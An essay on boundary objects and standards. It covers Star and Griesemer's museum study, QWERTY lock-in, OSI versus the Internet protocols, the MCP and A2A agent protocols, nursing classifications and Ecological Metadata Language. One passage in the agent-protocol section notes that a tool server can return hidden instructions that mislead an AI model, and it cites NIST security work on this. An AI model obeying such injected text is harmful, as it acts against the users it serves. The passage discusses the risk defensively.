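Star's study of brain research in nineteenth-century Britain gives a good example of an object that is loosely defined when groups share it. The physiologist David Ferrier had mapped the functions of a monkey's brain by applying electric current to its surface. He had no human subjects, so he copied the circles that marked these areas onto a drawing of a human brain. Star compares this to explaining the traffic in Cleveland with a plan of the Paris metro. The map was still a great success. Doctors and physiologists could point to it while they exchanged findings, and they adapted it when they needed a precise map for an operation or an experiment. But someone may mistake the shared version for the precise one. A vague term, such as "risk" in AI standards, can also hide a disagreement until people have to act on the term.

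The field form fits this premise less well, because it was precise for everyone who used it. It left only the purpose open, so a collector could fill it in without accepting Grinnell's theory. Many technical standards likewise fix a dimension or procedure exactly but let people use it for their own purposes.

Pay and authority, rather than boundary objects, could explain much of the cooperation at the Berkeley museum. Alexander hired and fired its staff and approved its expeditions. Grinnell had more faith in "the salaried field man who turns in everything he finds" than in buying specimens. Star and Griesemer do not compare the museum with one that had money but no common forms, and they call their discussion suggestive rather than conclusive. They also admit to a "managerial bias", because the archives hold far more about the director and the patron than about the collectors. In an endnote,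 they thank a referee for pointing out the importance of conflict and authority.

According to doc.surf's encyclopedia entry *boundary object*, Isto Huvila uses archaeological reports to argue that creating a boundary object is always to some degree an expression of hegemony, or dominance by one group. Grinnell's form supports this view, since he decided what collectors had to record. Star and Griesemer hold that procedures which simply impose one group's vision "are sure to fail". That seems too strong, because a group with enough money or legal power can keep an unpopular form in use for a long time.

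### What is not a boundary object

As the concept spread, people kept asking Star whether everything was a boundary object. In a message to an academic mailing list, *some thoughts on boundary objects* (Star, 1997), she replied that what matters is where the concept helps analysis. She found it most useful at a middle scale, for reasonably long-lasting arrangements between communities, rather than for something as brief as a single spoken sentence or as large as world peace.

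Before Star's 2010 article, most writers had taken from the 1989 study only "interpretive flexibility", the fact that people understand the same thing differently, which is true of almost anything. Star explains in the article that a boundary object also has a material or organisational structure, which grows out of what the groups need to know and do to work together. She adds that the groups move back and forth between a vague version that they share and more precise versions that each adapts to its own work. She uses "object" for anything that people act towards and with, so a theory can be one, and "boundary" for a space that groups share rather than an edge that divides them.

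Asked about national flags, Star agrees that Americans interpret their flag in many ways, but thinks this observation is not very useful. She would rather study how the people who make, advertise and sell flags organise their work. A single word is not usually a boundary object either, although a few words on the Rosetta Stone might have been one while archaeologists and classicists worked together to interpret them.

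These conditions make the concept easier to test. Anyone who calls a document a boundary object should be able to name the groups that use it, the work they do with it, and the version each group keeps for itself. A mission statement that employees read in different ways and never use would not qualify.

### How loose objects harden into standards

Star also describes how a boundary object can become a standard or part of an infrastructure over time. In a passage that Moore quotes from the English text, she writes that people, often administrators or regulators, "try to control the tacking back-and forth" between the loose and precise versions. They try to make the two equivalent so that one version can serve everyone. In her example, older land maps often worked as boundary objects, but digital mapping systems convert them into standard coordinates and databases, which removes the difference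 between the shared map and the local ones.

Standards produce residual categories, such as "none of the above" or "not elsewhere classified". Star found a physical leftover in the museum's archive, a dried-up bluebird in a box of receipts from an expedition to the Mojave Desert. In an accompanying letter, the sender said he had found the bird in his front yard and hoped Grinnell could identify it. The bird was useless to a professional biologist without a proper label or a record of its habitat, but Grinnell had kept it.

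A form can also leave out information. The nineteenth-century brain researchers gave the families of epileptic patients printed sheets for recording seizures, with checklists for symptoms and times. In the margins, the families wrote that the patient had eaten too much hot soup, gone out in the night air or ridden alone in a carriage. The doctors filed the sheets and treated these notes as unimportant.

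Residual categories can harm the people who end up in them. But those people may form their own communities and, as they begin to work with others, create new boundary objects, which starts the cycle again.

Star gives little evidence for the cycle as a whole, because she does not follow any one object through all of it. She uses digital mapping to illustrate how objects become standards, and the bluebird and the marginal notes to illustrate what standards leave out. She offers the cycle as a sketch and calls for historical research, since many of these processes take decades or centuries. The order can also vary. At Berkeley the standard came early, because Grinnell had worked out his strict recording system before the museum opened, and looser shared objects developed around it.

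### Standardized packages and boundary negotiating artifacts

Boundary objects are loose enough to let groups keep their differences, but they are less good at establishing a fact that everyone accepts. The sociologist Joan Fujimura made this point in 1992 and proposed the term "standardized package" for a combination of boundary objects and standard methods that leaves less open to interpretation. Her example was cancer research in the 1980s. The package consisted of the theory that a cell's normal genes can turn into genes that cause cancer, and recombinant DNA techniques, which let researchers isolate and copy genes. Specialists in different fields could all use loose terms such as "gene" and "cancer", while the shared techniques narrowed what each laboratory did with those terms and made the results easier to compare. Laboratories could adopt the package and still pursue their own problems,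 and the theory spread quickly.

Berkeley's collectors also shared strict methods, but they did not have to accept Grinnell's theory or even know about it. A laboratory that adopted the cancer package took on the theory along with the techniques. This gives a package more power to settle scientific questions, but its users have to agree on more.

Charlotte Lee, who studies cooperative work, raised a different objection in 2007. She thought "boundary object" had become a catch-all term that hid the difference between boundary objects and what she called "boundary negotiating artifacts". A boundary object meets the needs of each group, whereas people may use a negotiating artifact to challenge an arrangement and may never agree on what it means. Lee had observed people using negotiating artifacts to design a museum exhibition, a job for which they had few established routines. They used sketches,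 lists and other documents to promote their ideas, win support and work out who was responsible for what.

*Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026) applies Lee's idea to AI regulatory sandboxes. Under the EU's AI Act, a sandbox is a controlled setting in which a national authority supervises and advises a company that is developing an AI system. Every member state must set up at least one. The company often struggles to turn legal requirements into engineering tasks, and the authority may have little or no experience of testing AI. An earlier paper by Deckenbrunnen and others had treated the AI system and the regulation as the boundary objects that the two sides share.

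Landa-Oregi and colleagues built a software tool to help companies, authorities and outside technical experts discuss these objects. Users describe the AI system, choose tests and checklists from a catalogue, see the results on a shared dashboard and receive an automatic report. The team developed the tool in three rounds. They first presented the concept to ten people at a technology event, but only the technical users really understood it. They then showed a prototype to 40 people at an AI festival and 60 at a workshop that included national authorities. Participants found it too focused on technical testing, which some companies in a sandbox would not need, so the team added checklists for lower-risk systems and an opening step for describing the system. About 70 people saw the new version, and both technical and non-technical users responded well.

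Landa-Oregi and colleagues use Lee's term in a milder sense than her objection suggests. They see negotiating artifacts as a way to work out what boundary objects mean and eventually stabilise them, so disagreement becomes a stage on the way to a settled object. Much of their tool also resembles what Grinnell's collectors used, since the catalogue is a repository and the report is a standardised form. The feedback they describe is mostly about whether people could understand and use the tool, not whether it helped a company and a regulator work through a dispute.

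Such disputes are likely to arise over what the results mean. Landa-Oregi and colleagues point out that 99 per cent accuracy in detecting objects may be good enough for a security camera but is unacceptable for a self-driving car detecting pedestrians. A company and an authority can see the same figure on the dashboard, but they might disagree about whether it is high enough. The team has not yet tried the dashboard in a working sandbox, where such a disagreement could occur.

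## Interfaces, gateways and the weight of what is already installed

Grinnell's field form let trappers and zoologists work together because it specified what passed between them without requiring them to share a purpose. An interface standard does much the same for machines. It specifies what one system must send and what it can expect back, and leaves the rest to whoever builds each system. A web browser and a web server can run on different hardware and belong to different companies, as long as both follow the same rules for requesting and sending a page.

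Engineers call this "black-boxing". Only the outside of the box matters to everyone else, so its owner can rebuild the inside without disturbing the larger system (Hanseth, Monteiro and Hatling, 1996, *Developing Information Infrastructure*). A product can contain many such boxes. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) cites an estimate that a typical laptop implements between 250 and 500 compatibility standards.

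### Counting the connections

Suppose *n* systems need to exchange data and each uses a different format. Linking them directly takes one translator for each pair, or *n*(*n* − 1)/2 in total. With a common format, each system needs only one adapter, or *n* in total. For three systems, both methods need three. Ten systems need 45 translators or 10 adapters, and a hundred need 4,950 translators or 100 adapters.

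The calculation is slightly different when the systems fall into two groups and each system only has to connect to those in the other group. If 20 AI applications each use 50 tools, such as calendars and databases, programmers must write 20 × 50 = 1,000 connectors. With a shared protocol, they write one adapter for each application and one for each tool, for a total of 70. A new tool then needs one adapter instead of 20 connectors.

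This assumes that every application needs every tool. If each application used only three, 60 direct connectors would be enough. An adapter for a general interface may also be harder to write than a connector for one known partner. But if every application does need every tool, the shared protocol still saves work unless an adapter takes more than 14 times as much effort as a connector. Hanseth and colleagues accept that separate agreements between partners can work for a few parties, but not for a large community that shares an infrastructure.

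The arithmetic also leaves out the effort of agreeing on the interface. Farrell and Simcoe model this as a game between two firms that prefer different designs. Each firm earns *B* if they use different designs and *C* if they use the same one, where *C* is larger than *B*. A firm earns an extra *D* if the shared design is the one it prefers. If *B* is 4, *C* is 6 and *D* is 3, the firm that gets its way earns 9 and the other earns 6. Both do better than they would with separate designs, but each has a reason to fight over the extra 3. If *D* is close to zero, the firms may settle the matter in a meeting. *D* tends to be large when a firm owns patents on one design, has a head start in building it, or has already sold a lot of equipment that uses it.

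### Gateways

A gateway is a device or program that lets otherwise incompatible systems work together, so that neither has to adopt the other's standard. *L'économie des passerelles technologiques et l'évolution des réseaux* (David and Bunn, 1991) develops the idea from the history of American electricity supply. In the late 1880s, companies selling direct current fought a public "battle of the currents" with companies selling alternating current. Direct current already served many city centres, but it was expensive to send far at the low voltages customers used. Transformers could raise alternating current to a high voltage for transmission and lower it again at the other end, but trams and factory motors built for direct current could not run on alternating current.

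The rotary converter was a spinning machine that converted alternating current into direct current. With one in a local substation, a utility could generate alternating current at a large, distant plant and still supply its old direct-current customers. David and Bunn, who examine the years from 1890 to 1910, stress the converter's influence on the spread of alternating current and the displacement of direct current. The gateway kept the older equipment in use for a time, but it also removed a strong reason for the equipment's owners to resist the newer system.

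A gateway has several advantages over a single standard, according to Farrell and Simcoe. Nobody has to bear the whole cost of switching, and people can keep the system they prefer. The two sides need not agree on a common design first, since each can publish its specifications and let the other build a converter. But conversion may lose or degrade something, and someone has to pay for the converter.

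A gateway is most attractive when there are only two or three systems, each with a lot of equipment that is expensive to replace. It makes sense if building it, running it and putting up with its losses costs less than replacing the equipment. A single standard becomes more attractive when the old equipment is about to wear out, or as the number of systems grows, because each pair may need its own gateway.

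Who controls the gateway also matters. When Atari built a converter so that its customers could play games written for Nintendo's console, Nintendo blocked it by asserting intellectual property rights based on an encryption chip in each game. Even a gateway that everyone can use may have unwelcome effects. *Competing Network Technologies* (2009) models competition between an established network technology and a newcomer, using the old and new versions of the Internet Protocol as an example. In this model, better gateways never hurt the newcomer, but they can reduce the total number of people who adopt either technology.

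### How a keyboard gets locked in

Many products become more valuable to each user as more people use them, which economists call a network effect. The effect can be direct, as with telephones, or indirect, as when a popular games console attracts more games. Network effects can lead to lock-in, where people stay with a standard because switching alone would leave them worse off, even if they might all benefit if they switched together.

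The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces it to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The metal bars that carried the letters tended to jam, so Sholes rearranged the keys by trial and error to reduce jamming. The gunmaker Remington took over manufacture in 1873 and made the final changes, one of which put all the letters of "TYPE WRITER" in the top row so that a salesman could type the brand name quickly.

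QWERTY's early lead was small. Remington's typewriter cost $125, the company's typewriter business was close to bankruptcy in 1878, and the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Competitors soon sold typewriters that had no bars to jam. Some used an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that could spell more than 70 per cent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of typewriters without bars began to offer QWERTY as an option.

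David's explanation starts in the late 1880s, when the first touch typists learned on Remington's keyboard. A typewriter was worth more to an office if typists knew its layout, and a typist's skill was worth more if many offices had matching machines. David calls this *technical interrelatedness*. It led to *economies of scale* across the system, since each additional QWERTY office gave students more reason to learn the layout, and each student who learned it gave offices more reason to choose QWERTY.

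The third ingredient was *quasi-irreversibility of investment*. Typists could not easily unlearn a layout, while changing the keys on a machine became cheaper and cheaper for manufacturers, so the manufacturers adapted to the typists. This could happen without any company suppressing a rival keyboard or anyone choosing irrationally.

David uses an urn of coloured balls to show why a small lead can matter so much. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue, and each ball drawn at random is put back with another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the chance of drawing red again rises from one-half to two-thirds. In this version, the proportions eventually settle, usually with plenty of both colours left. David relies on a theorem by the economist Brian Arthur and his colleagues about a stronger version, in which the advantage of being ahead keeps growing until one colour takes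 over almost completely. Nobody can predict which colour it will be, because that depends largely on the first few draws.

### The case against the QWERTY story

David went further and argued that the market had standardised on "the wrong system". He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s with a keyboard that August Dvorak had patented in the 1930s. The experiments reportedly showed that the extra speed would repay the cost of retraining a typist within ten days of full-time work.

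Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found almost no evidence that QWERTY was inferior and concluded that it was about as good as any alternative. *Typing Errors*, their 1996 article in *Reason*, describes their search for the Navy study. Several large libraries did not have it, and Liebowitz and Margolis eventually got a copy from an organisation of Dvorak enthusiasts based in the attic of a Vermont farmhouse.

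In the Navy study, 14 typists retrained on Dvorak keyboards for 83 hours, and their average speed rose 75 per cent, from 32 to 56 words a minute. Another 18 typists had further training on QWERTY and improved by only 28 per cent from 29 words a minute. But the report did not explain how the Navy chose either group. It also compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last, but the average of the QWERTY group's first four tests with the average of its last four. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that averaging the early tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the keyboard's patent, was the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies during the war, and a later researcher reported that he had run the experiment himself.

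Liebowitz and Margolis also cite three ergonomic studies that found smaller advantages for Dvorak, with typists 2.3, 5 and 6.2 per cent faster. If retraining takes 83 hours, a typist who becomes 5 per cent faster has to type for 1,660 hours to make up the lost work. That is most of a working year for someone who does nothing else, and more than four years for someone who types for an hour a day.

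Liebowitz and Margolis make the objection more general in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. "Path dependence" means that earlier events constrain later choices, and they argue that economists use the term for three different situations. In the first, earlier events determined which of several equally good options people adopted. In the second, people adopted an option that later turned out to be worse, though nobody could have known this at the time. In the third, people ended up with a worse option even though a better one was known and achievable. Only the third is a market failure, and Liebowitz and Margolis think that convincing examples of it are rare.

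The evidence supports them on the keyboard. But even if QWERTY is not a bad layout, David's mechanism explains why makers of very different typewriters converged on it, and why it stayed in use after typewriters no longer had bars that jammed. Railways show the same pattern. According to the economic history encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence*, new lines have nearly always adopted the gauge of the lines they connect to, even when their engineers favoured another.

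Liebowitz and Margolis's test also makes market failure hard to find almost by definition. If everyone would gain from switching together but organising the switch would cost too much, they count that cost like any other and conclude that not switching is efficient. This may be the right way to decide whether a government should intervene today, but it does not show that the early choice was unimportant, since a different choice might have given everyone a better standard at no extra cost. Farrell and Simcoe doubt that anyone can settle the dispute with data, because researchers would need cases where chance gave an early lead to a clearly better or worse product.

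Lock-in has limits. Computer users moved from the operating system CP/M to DOS and then to Windows. People who switched from DOS to Windows could keep most of their hardware, while those who switched to a Macintosh had to replace most of it. A new system has a much better chance if it works with what people already own.

### Why a successful standard is hard to change

Computer networks need stable standards so that machines can communicate, but designers also have to change those standards if the network is to survive, because new uses keep appearing. Hanseth and colleagues studied this problem in two sets of communication standards, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) and the Internet protocols.

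ISO developed OSI through national representatives and formal votes. Committees wrote complete specifications, which vendors were then supposed to turn into products. Most Western governments decided to use OSI in their public sectors, but it spread slowly. The protocols were so large and ambiguous that vendors struggled to build compatible versions. The protocols also offered so many options that governments wrote long "profiles" specifying which ones to use, and two countries' profiles were likely to be incompatible. OSI could not run alongside other networks, and one participant called it "installed base hostile", meaning that it ignored the equipment and software people already had.

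Anyone could join the groups that developed the Internet's standards, and the groups did not try to balance national representation. A standard could reach the last of three stages only after at least two independent teams had built working versions and people had evaluated them. Engineers therefore found many of the problems while a standard still had few users.

Even these standards became harder to change as their use spread. The Internet Protocol, or IP, gives each connected machine an address. Engineers developed and tested four versions of it between 1974 and 1978, then left it practically unchanged for about fifteen years. By the mid-1990s addresses were running short, but the number of connected computers had grown from about 1,000 in 1985 to some 10 million in July 1995. Nobody could switch off the network to replace the protocol, and a machine that used only a new kind of address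 would be unable to communicate with older machines.

Other standards depended on IP too. An internal Internet report found that a new version of IP would require revisions to at least 58 of 201 standards: 27 of the 51 full standards, 6 of the 20 draft standards and 25 of the 130 proposed ones. Every organisation also had a reason to wait for the others to move first.

Hanseth and colleagues identify two design principles that keep change possible. One is layering, in which each layer offers a fixed service to the layer above and uses a fixed service from the layer below. Engineers can then replace one layer without changing the others. OSI's email standard broke this principle by mixing a person's identity with the route for reaching them. If an organisation changed its network provider, all its staff needed new addresses.

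The other principle is to keep each module "lean", with few features and little overlap with other modules. OSI had seven neatly separated layers, but its designers packed so much into the protocols that vendors could barely implement them, let alone change them. On the Web, by contrast, a browser could skip any page element it did not recognize, or show it as plain text, so designers could add features without breaking older browsers.

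Standardisation can support flexibility, because fixing an interface lets people change the parts on either side of it. But someone has to decide where the interface goes before knowing what will need to change, and a choice that works well at first can become a poor fit a decade later. Monteiro, Pollock and colleagues warn in *From Artefacts to Infrastructures* that systems designed to be future-proof often become legacy systems that later designers have to work around.

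The later history of IP supports most of this analysis. The new version, IPv6, has had to run alongside the old one for decades. However, the old version has lasted much longer than the ten years some experts predicted in the mid-1990s. One reason is that home and office routers let many devices share a single public address. These routers are gateways, and they made replacing the old version less urgent.

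### Protocols for AI agents

AI developers have recently faced the same choices with agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by using other software. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI applications to tools and data. The application contains a program called a client, and the tool's provider runs one called a server. When they connect, they agree on a version of the protocol and declare which optional features they support. The client then requests a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs. If the AI model selects a tool, the client sends the request and the server returns the result. A company can put an MCP server in front of a twenty-year-old database without changing the database.

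In April 2025 Google announced Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for communication between agents. An agent publishes an "agent card", a file that describes what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent can then send it a task and receive progress reports and results, without seeing the first agent's internal reasoning or tools. MCP and A2A match the two sums above. MCP connects a group of applications to a group of tools, while A2A connects agents that may each need to work with any of the others.

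Both protocols came from companies rather than from a formal committee of national bodies. Google transferred A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, in June 2025. Anthropic gave MCP to a new Agentic AI Foundation under the Linux Foundation in December 2025, with OpenAI and the payments company Block as co-founders. MCP's existing maintainers kept control of its technical direction. A company might give up ownership in this way because, as Farrell and Simcoe describe, other firms hesitate to build on a design if its owner could later raise the price of access or change the rules. Xerox researchers gave away the Ethernet networking protocol through a standards organisation to remove that fear.

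Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public MCP servers in December 2025, and 97 million monthly downloads of the main software kits for building with the protocol. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had added support for MCP to their products. More than 100 companies supported A2A when the Linux Foundation took it over. These figures show that developers were interested, but they are weaker evidence of reliance, because automated systems download the same software repeatedly and a company can support a protocol without using it much. Star and Ruhleder's search for users of the Worm Community System is a good reason not to treat a list of sites as a count of users.

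MCP's early revisions show the value of layers. The first version used two web addresses to connect to a remote server, one for a continuous stream of incoming messages and one for outgoing requests. In March 2025 the maintainers replaced these with a single address. A client that supported only the new method could not reach a server that supported only the old one, so the specification explained how servers could offer both and how clients could try the new method and fall back on the old one. The basic message format and the method for connecting to tools on the user's own computer stayed the same.

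The maintainers also added a way to send requests in batches in March 2025, then removed it in June. A2A's designers changed the standard file name for agent cards that summer, so a program that looked only for the old name would not find the card. Such changes are irritating but manageable while a protocol is young. They would be much more disruptive if hospitals and banks had spent years building on the earlier versions.

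MCP's optional features recreate a problem that OSI had. One MCP application might support only tools, while another also lets a server put questions to the user. Both can truthfully claim to support MCP, but a server that depends on asking questions will work properly only with the second. Declaring features at the start of a connection prevents confusion about what each side supports, but it doesn't supply missing features.

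Lock-in may be weaker here than it was for typewriters. An adapter is usually a small program, and AI models can now write much of it, so a software company can switch protocols more easily than a typist could learn a new keyboard. AI models also make a thousand separate connectors easier to build. But someone still has to check each connector for security flaws and repair it when a tool changes, and that work grows with the number of connectors.

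A shared protocol also does not ensure that a tool is safe to use. A server can describe its tool inaccurately, or return text with hidden instructions that mislead the model. The US standards agency NIST has focused on these gaps instead of writing a competing protocol. In February 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols and research on the security and identity of agents. NIST's cybersecurity centre also proposed a project on how organisations can identify agents and limit what they are allowed to do. For example, if an agent asks a bank's server to make a payment, the bank needs to know whose agent it is and whether that person authorised the payment.

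These were plans and consultations, not finished standards, but they build on work NIST already does. Its March 2026 slides list better ways to measure whether AI systems are trustworthy, evaluations of American and foreign systems, and voluntary agreements to test leading developers' models before release (NIST, 2026). Methods from this work could help show whether an agent resists misleading instructions, which programs cannot establish just by exchanging correctly formatted messages.

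### Standards for a chain of separate firms

Yoo (2026), in *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, argues that the main purpose of AI standards should be to connect firms. One company may supply the data for an AI product, another train a general model, a third adapt it and a fourth sell it. Standards can specify what each firm is responsible for, what it will receive from the others and how to check their work. Yoo expects different industries to need different standards, since a single one could hardly cover both self-driving cars and hiring.

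MCP supports part of this argument, because it lets a company offer a tool to many AI applications without negotiating with each developer. But Yoo goes too far in claiming that the only alternative is for one company to provide the whole system, since firms can also make separate agreements with each partner. The connector arithmetic shows why these agreements become expensive as the number of partners grows, but they are still possible.

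Yoo wants standards to cover much more than connecting software, including performance requirements, information about training data, testing methods, protection against attacks and a statement of acceptable risk. Yoo's example is an IEEE standard for automated driving, which covers seven common traffic scenarios. It lists 23 attributes that people can verify by inspection and six that only real-world use can demonstrate. A buyer could learn a lot from such a document, but writing it requires judgements about safety as well as agreement on an interface.

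Yoo expects standards for the supply chain to reduce bias and error as a side effect. Firms need to know that the components they buy are reliable, and the seller of the final product has a strong incentive to avoid faults because it bears most of the liability. This is plausible when the customer suffers from the fault and can trace it, but less convincing when the harm falls on someone else. An employer may be satisfied with a hiring system that saves time, while a rejected applicant never learns that the system misread their CV.

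Yoo acknowledges that voluntary standards can suffer from poor adoption, capture by industry and a race to the bottom, but replies that government rules have similar weaknesses. Mueller and Yoo likewise defend private standards as a "second-best" approach when ideal governance is out of reach. This is a fair way to compare institutions, but the answer may depend on the kind of standard. Firms that want their software to connect will usually notice when an interface fails and have a reason to fix it. An applicant rejected by a system is outside the supply chain, and needs someone else outside it to require checks for the system's errors.

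## The invisible work of making and using standards

When a company connects its software through a protocol such as MCP, someone still has to repair the connection each time a tool changes. Sociologists call such labour invisible work if a system depends on it but official descriptions, job titles or budgets leave it out. Star and Strauss argue in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* (1999) that no work is visible or invisible in itself. People infer that work is going on from indicators such as "straining muscles" or a finished object, and they can disagree about which indicators count.

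Housework is a good example. Before the women's movement of the 1970s, people mostly saw cleaning a home and raising children as acts of love or part of a natural role. Campaigners such as the British group Wages for Housework argued that these activities were work and had economic value. Star and Strauss also mention the Canadian census of May 1996, which was the first to ask about unpaid work, so the government began counting chores that Canadians were already doing.

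### Articulation work and three kinds of invisibility

Articulation work is the adjusting and coordinating that makes a formal procedure succeed in a real situation. A plan for a job usually leaves it out, because nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong. Star and Strauss, citing research by Kjeld Schmidt and Carla Simone, note that articulation work can also create more articulation work. For example, if two teams' schedules clash, someone has to call a meeting to sort them out, and scheduling that meeting takes further coordination.

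According to a summary by the podcast Talking About Organizations, Star and Strauss describe three kinds of invisibility. In the first, people see the product but not the worker, as when the employer of a domestic cleaner notices the clean room but treats the cleaner as a "non-person". In the second, people see the worker but not the work. For example, few people notice that a nurse is calming a frightened patient while she changes a dressing. In the third, people see neither, as when a manager who never visits a ward uses a table of figures to decide how many staff it needs.

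Standards often produce invisible work because real cases do not fit them exactly. In *Reckoning with Standards*, Star and Lampland (2009) describe a friend who had just moved to the Netherlands and tried to make an appointment at a tax preparer's office. The office's electronic calendar required a phone number, and she had no phone. She offered to make one up, the clerk gratefully agreed, and the computer accepted 1-2-3-4-5-6-7, so she got her appointment. Anyone who later looked at the calendar would think that every client had a phone, and would not see that she and the clerk had worked around the form.

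The clerk was fitting a standard to local conditions, which is one of at least three jobs that standards require. Someone also has to write the standard, and someone has to maintain it by correcting mistakes and revising it as circumstances change. The people who write it are usually the easiest to identify, because they leave minutes, drafts and sometimes a list of contributors. The people who fit it are harder to identify, because they work everywhere the standard is used, and much of what they do looks like ordinary office work or slowness to comply.

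### Naming what nurses do

In the early 1990s, a team at the University of Iowa led by Joanne McCloskey and Gloria Bulechek tried to make nurses' work visible by writing a standard. Their Nursing Interventions Classification lists the treatments that nurses carry out, each with a name, a definition and a set of activities. It includes treatments an outsider would expect, such as wound care, as well as things that nurses had always done but rarely recorded, such as "humor" and "spiritual support".

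Bowker and Star studied the project with Stefan Timmermans and discuss it at length in *Sorting Things Out*. Hospitals often included nursing in the price of the room, so their accounts showed surgeons' work but not nurses' work. A shared vocabulary let nurses record their work in a form that administrators could cost and researchers could compare between hospitals.

Hospital managers could use the same list against nurses. With a record of each task, they can time the work, ask why one ward is slower than another, or give some tasks to cheaper staff. Star and Strauss make a similar point about companies, where managers need a complete description of a job to break it into separate tasks, detached from any one person's career. Such a description tends to miss the skills people pick up over years in the same team.

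Bowker and Star conclude that the Iowa team had to trade off comparability between hospitals, visibility for nurses and control over how they work. A very detailed list makes more of the work visible but leaves nurses less room for judgement. A vague one protects their judgement but makes it harder to compare hospitals or argue for more staff. Because Bowker and Star concentrated on how the team designed the classification, their study is good evidence that the designers faced this trade-off, but weaker evidence that hospitals later used the list to police nurses.

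### Departing from a protocol to make it work

A medical protocol prescribes what staff should do and in what order, so it comes closer to controlling their work than a list of treatments does. In 1997 Timmermans and Marc Berg published a study of two protocols, one for treating cancer and one for cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the emergency procedure for someone whose heart has stopped. They argue that universality is always "local universality". A protocol can work in many hospitals only if the staff in each one adapt it to their own patients, equipment and colleagues.

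Medical protocols build on existing standards and routines. A rule that sets a drug dose by a patient's blood count, for instance, is useless without a laboratory that counts cells in the usual way and reports the result in time. Protocols also depend on many people working together. In a resuscitation, one person may press on the chest while others manage the airway, prepare drugs and keep track of time, and they have to coordinate around a particular patient in a particular room. As they work, staff change parts of the protocol and use it for their own purposes.

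Timmermans and Berg see a tension in every protocol, which is supposed to change how people work but has to start from how they work already. A protocol would change nothing if it matched existing practice perfectly, but people could not follow it if it ignored that practice. On their account, staff's departures from the protocol are part of how it functions, and it would fail more often without them. This differs from the familiar complaint that rules are too rigid for real life.

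Enticott (2012) studied vets who test cattle for bovine tuberculosis. The official protocol presents the disease and the vet's expertise as the same everywhere. In practice, the vets replaced parts of the procedure with informal methods that varied from place to place. Enticott argues that these methods also sustained the standard and allowed the testing to work.

Informal methods may well help vets get through a herd and send in comparable results, but a shortcut could also make the test worse at finding infected animals while the paperwork looks the same. The idea of local universality explains why people who follow a protocol must also adapt it, but not how to tell a sensible adaptation from a dangerous one. To do that, researchers would have to compare outcomes for patients or cattle when staff followed the protocol and when they departed from it.

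### The Ecological Metadata Language

Some of the most detailed evidence on fitting a standard comes from ecology. The Long-Term Ecological Research network, founded in the United States in 1980, had more than 2,300 scientists and students in the 2000s and 26 research sites, including a hot desert, a pine forest and a coastal estuary. At each site, an information manager looked after the site's own databases. To compare data from different sites, scientists needed good metadata, or information about the data, such as who collected a sample, with what instrument and in what units.

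Ecological Metadata Language (EML) is a standard format for this information. A researcher and two doctoral students at a national ecology centre in Santa Barbara, California, produced the first version in 1997. The team grew and issued 17 versions between 1999 and 2002. In 2001 they showed a version they considered stable to the network's information managers, who liked it and adopted it by consensus.

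*Metadata Standards*, Millerand and Bowker's chapter in Lampland and Star's 2009 book, describes two accounts of what happened next. The developers and the network's coordinators considered EML a success because they had built the standard and the whole network had adopted it. The information managers thought it was not yet a success, because hardly anyone could use it. The first account appeared in official reports, and the second circulated mostly in conversation.

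Millerand and Bowker interviewed people on both sides, analysed documents and observed the work at two sites. *Making an Issue out of a Standard* (Millerand, Ribes and colleagues, 2013) gives a fuller account of the same research, concentrating on 2004 to 2006. The researchers conducted ten interviews about the standard and took part in more than 200 events connected with the network.

#### One unit of measurement

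One manager's experience shows why the work took so long. She had data on nutrients in water, with amounts in "micromoles", a unit that EML did not include. When she asked the laboratory, she learned that the figures were really micromoles per litre, which is a concentration rather than an amount of a substance. The scientists at her site had always used the short form and understood each other. She was not a chemist and had no reason to question it until she had to translate the data for strangers. She then went through her datasets one by one, guessed what each unusual unit meant, and asked the scientists to confirm it.

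Even correct units caused trouble. Another manager explained that "micromoles per litre" and "micromolar" are equal in size, but "micromolar" is correct only for dissolved substances, while "micromoles per litre" also covers particles. Oceanographers sometimes measure per kilogram of seawater instead, and converting between mass and volume depends on pressure. A third manager had plant measurements in "leaves per short shoot", which made sense for sea grass but not for most other plants. EML came with a dictionary of mainly physical units, but most of the sites used biological and ecological ones.

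The developers of Ecological Metadata Language (EML) had expected scientists to describe their own data in it, and their plans did not explicitly mention the information managers. Many scientists refused because they had little time or interest and the format could double the work of entering data. The managers took over the job on top of their existing duties. The developers' conversion software did not work with many of the sites' systems, so the managers wrote their own tools and shared them.

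#### From private trouble to common problem

At first almost everyone treated these difficulties as the fault of individual sites. The developers thought many managers lacked technical skills or used outdated databases, and they ran training workshops in 2001 and 2002. Many managers also assumed their problems were unique to them. Millerand and colleagues compare this with the sociologist C. Wright Mills's distinction between private troubles and public issues. Unemployment is a private trouble when one person lacks a job, but mass unemployment is a public issue that requires a different response.

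The managers began to change their minds when they found they could use each other's solutions. Two of them had made a spreadsheet template for converting data, and it spread to other sites. If the same template helped people in very different places, the cause of their difficulties was unlikely to be one manager's lack of training. Some managers also started comparing their lists of units, and by August 2005 they had a prototype of a shared online dictionary with units from six sites. Millerand and Bowker call it a boundary object, because managers could use it for their own data while the developers could use it to improve the standard. They think the discussions that went into making the dictionary were more useful to the managers than the dictionary itself.

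Surveys helped show that the delay was widespread. In December 2003, two years after the network adopted EML, seven of 21 sites reported having implemented it, and only three of them had at least a basic description for every dataset. According to the 2009 chapter, no site had completely implemented the standard after two years. These statements could both be true if complete implementation requires more than basic descriptions. By 2007 every site had officially implemented EML, but converting a single dataset was enough to qualify. Only half offered descriptions detailed enough for a computer to interpret the data.

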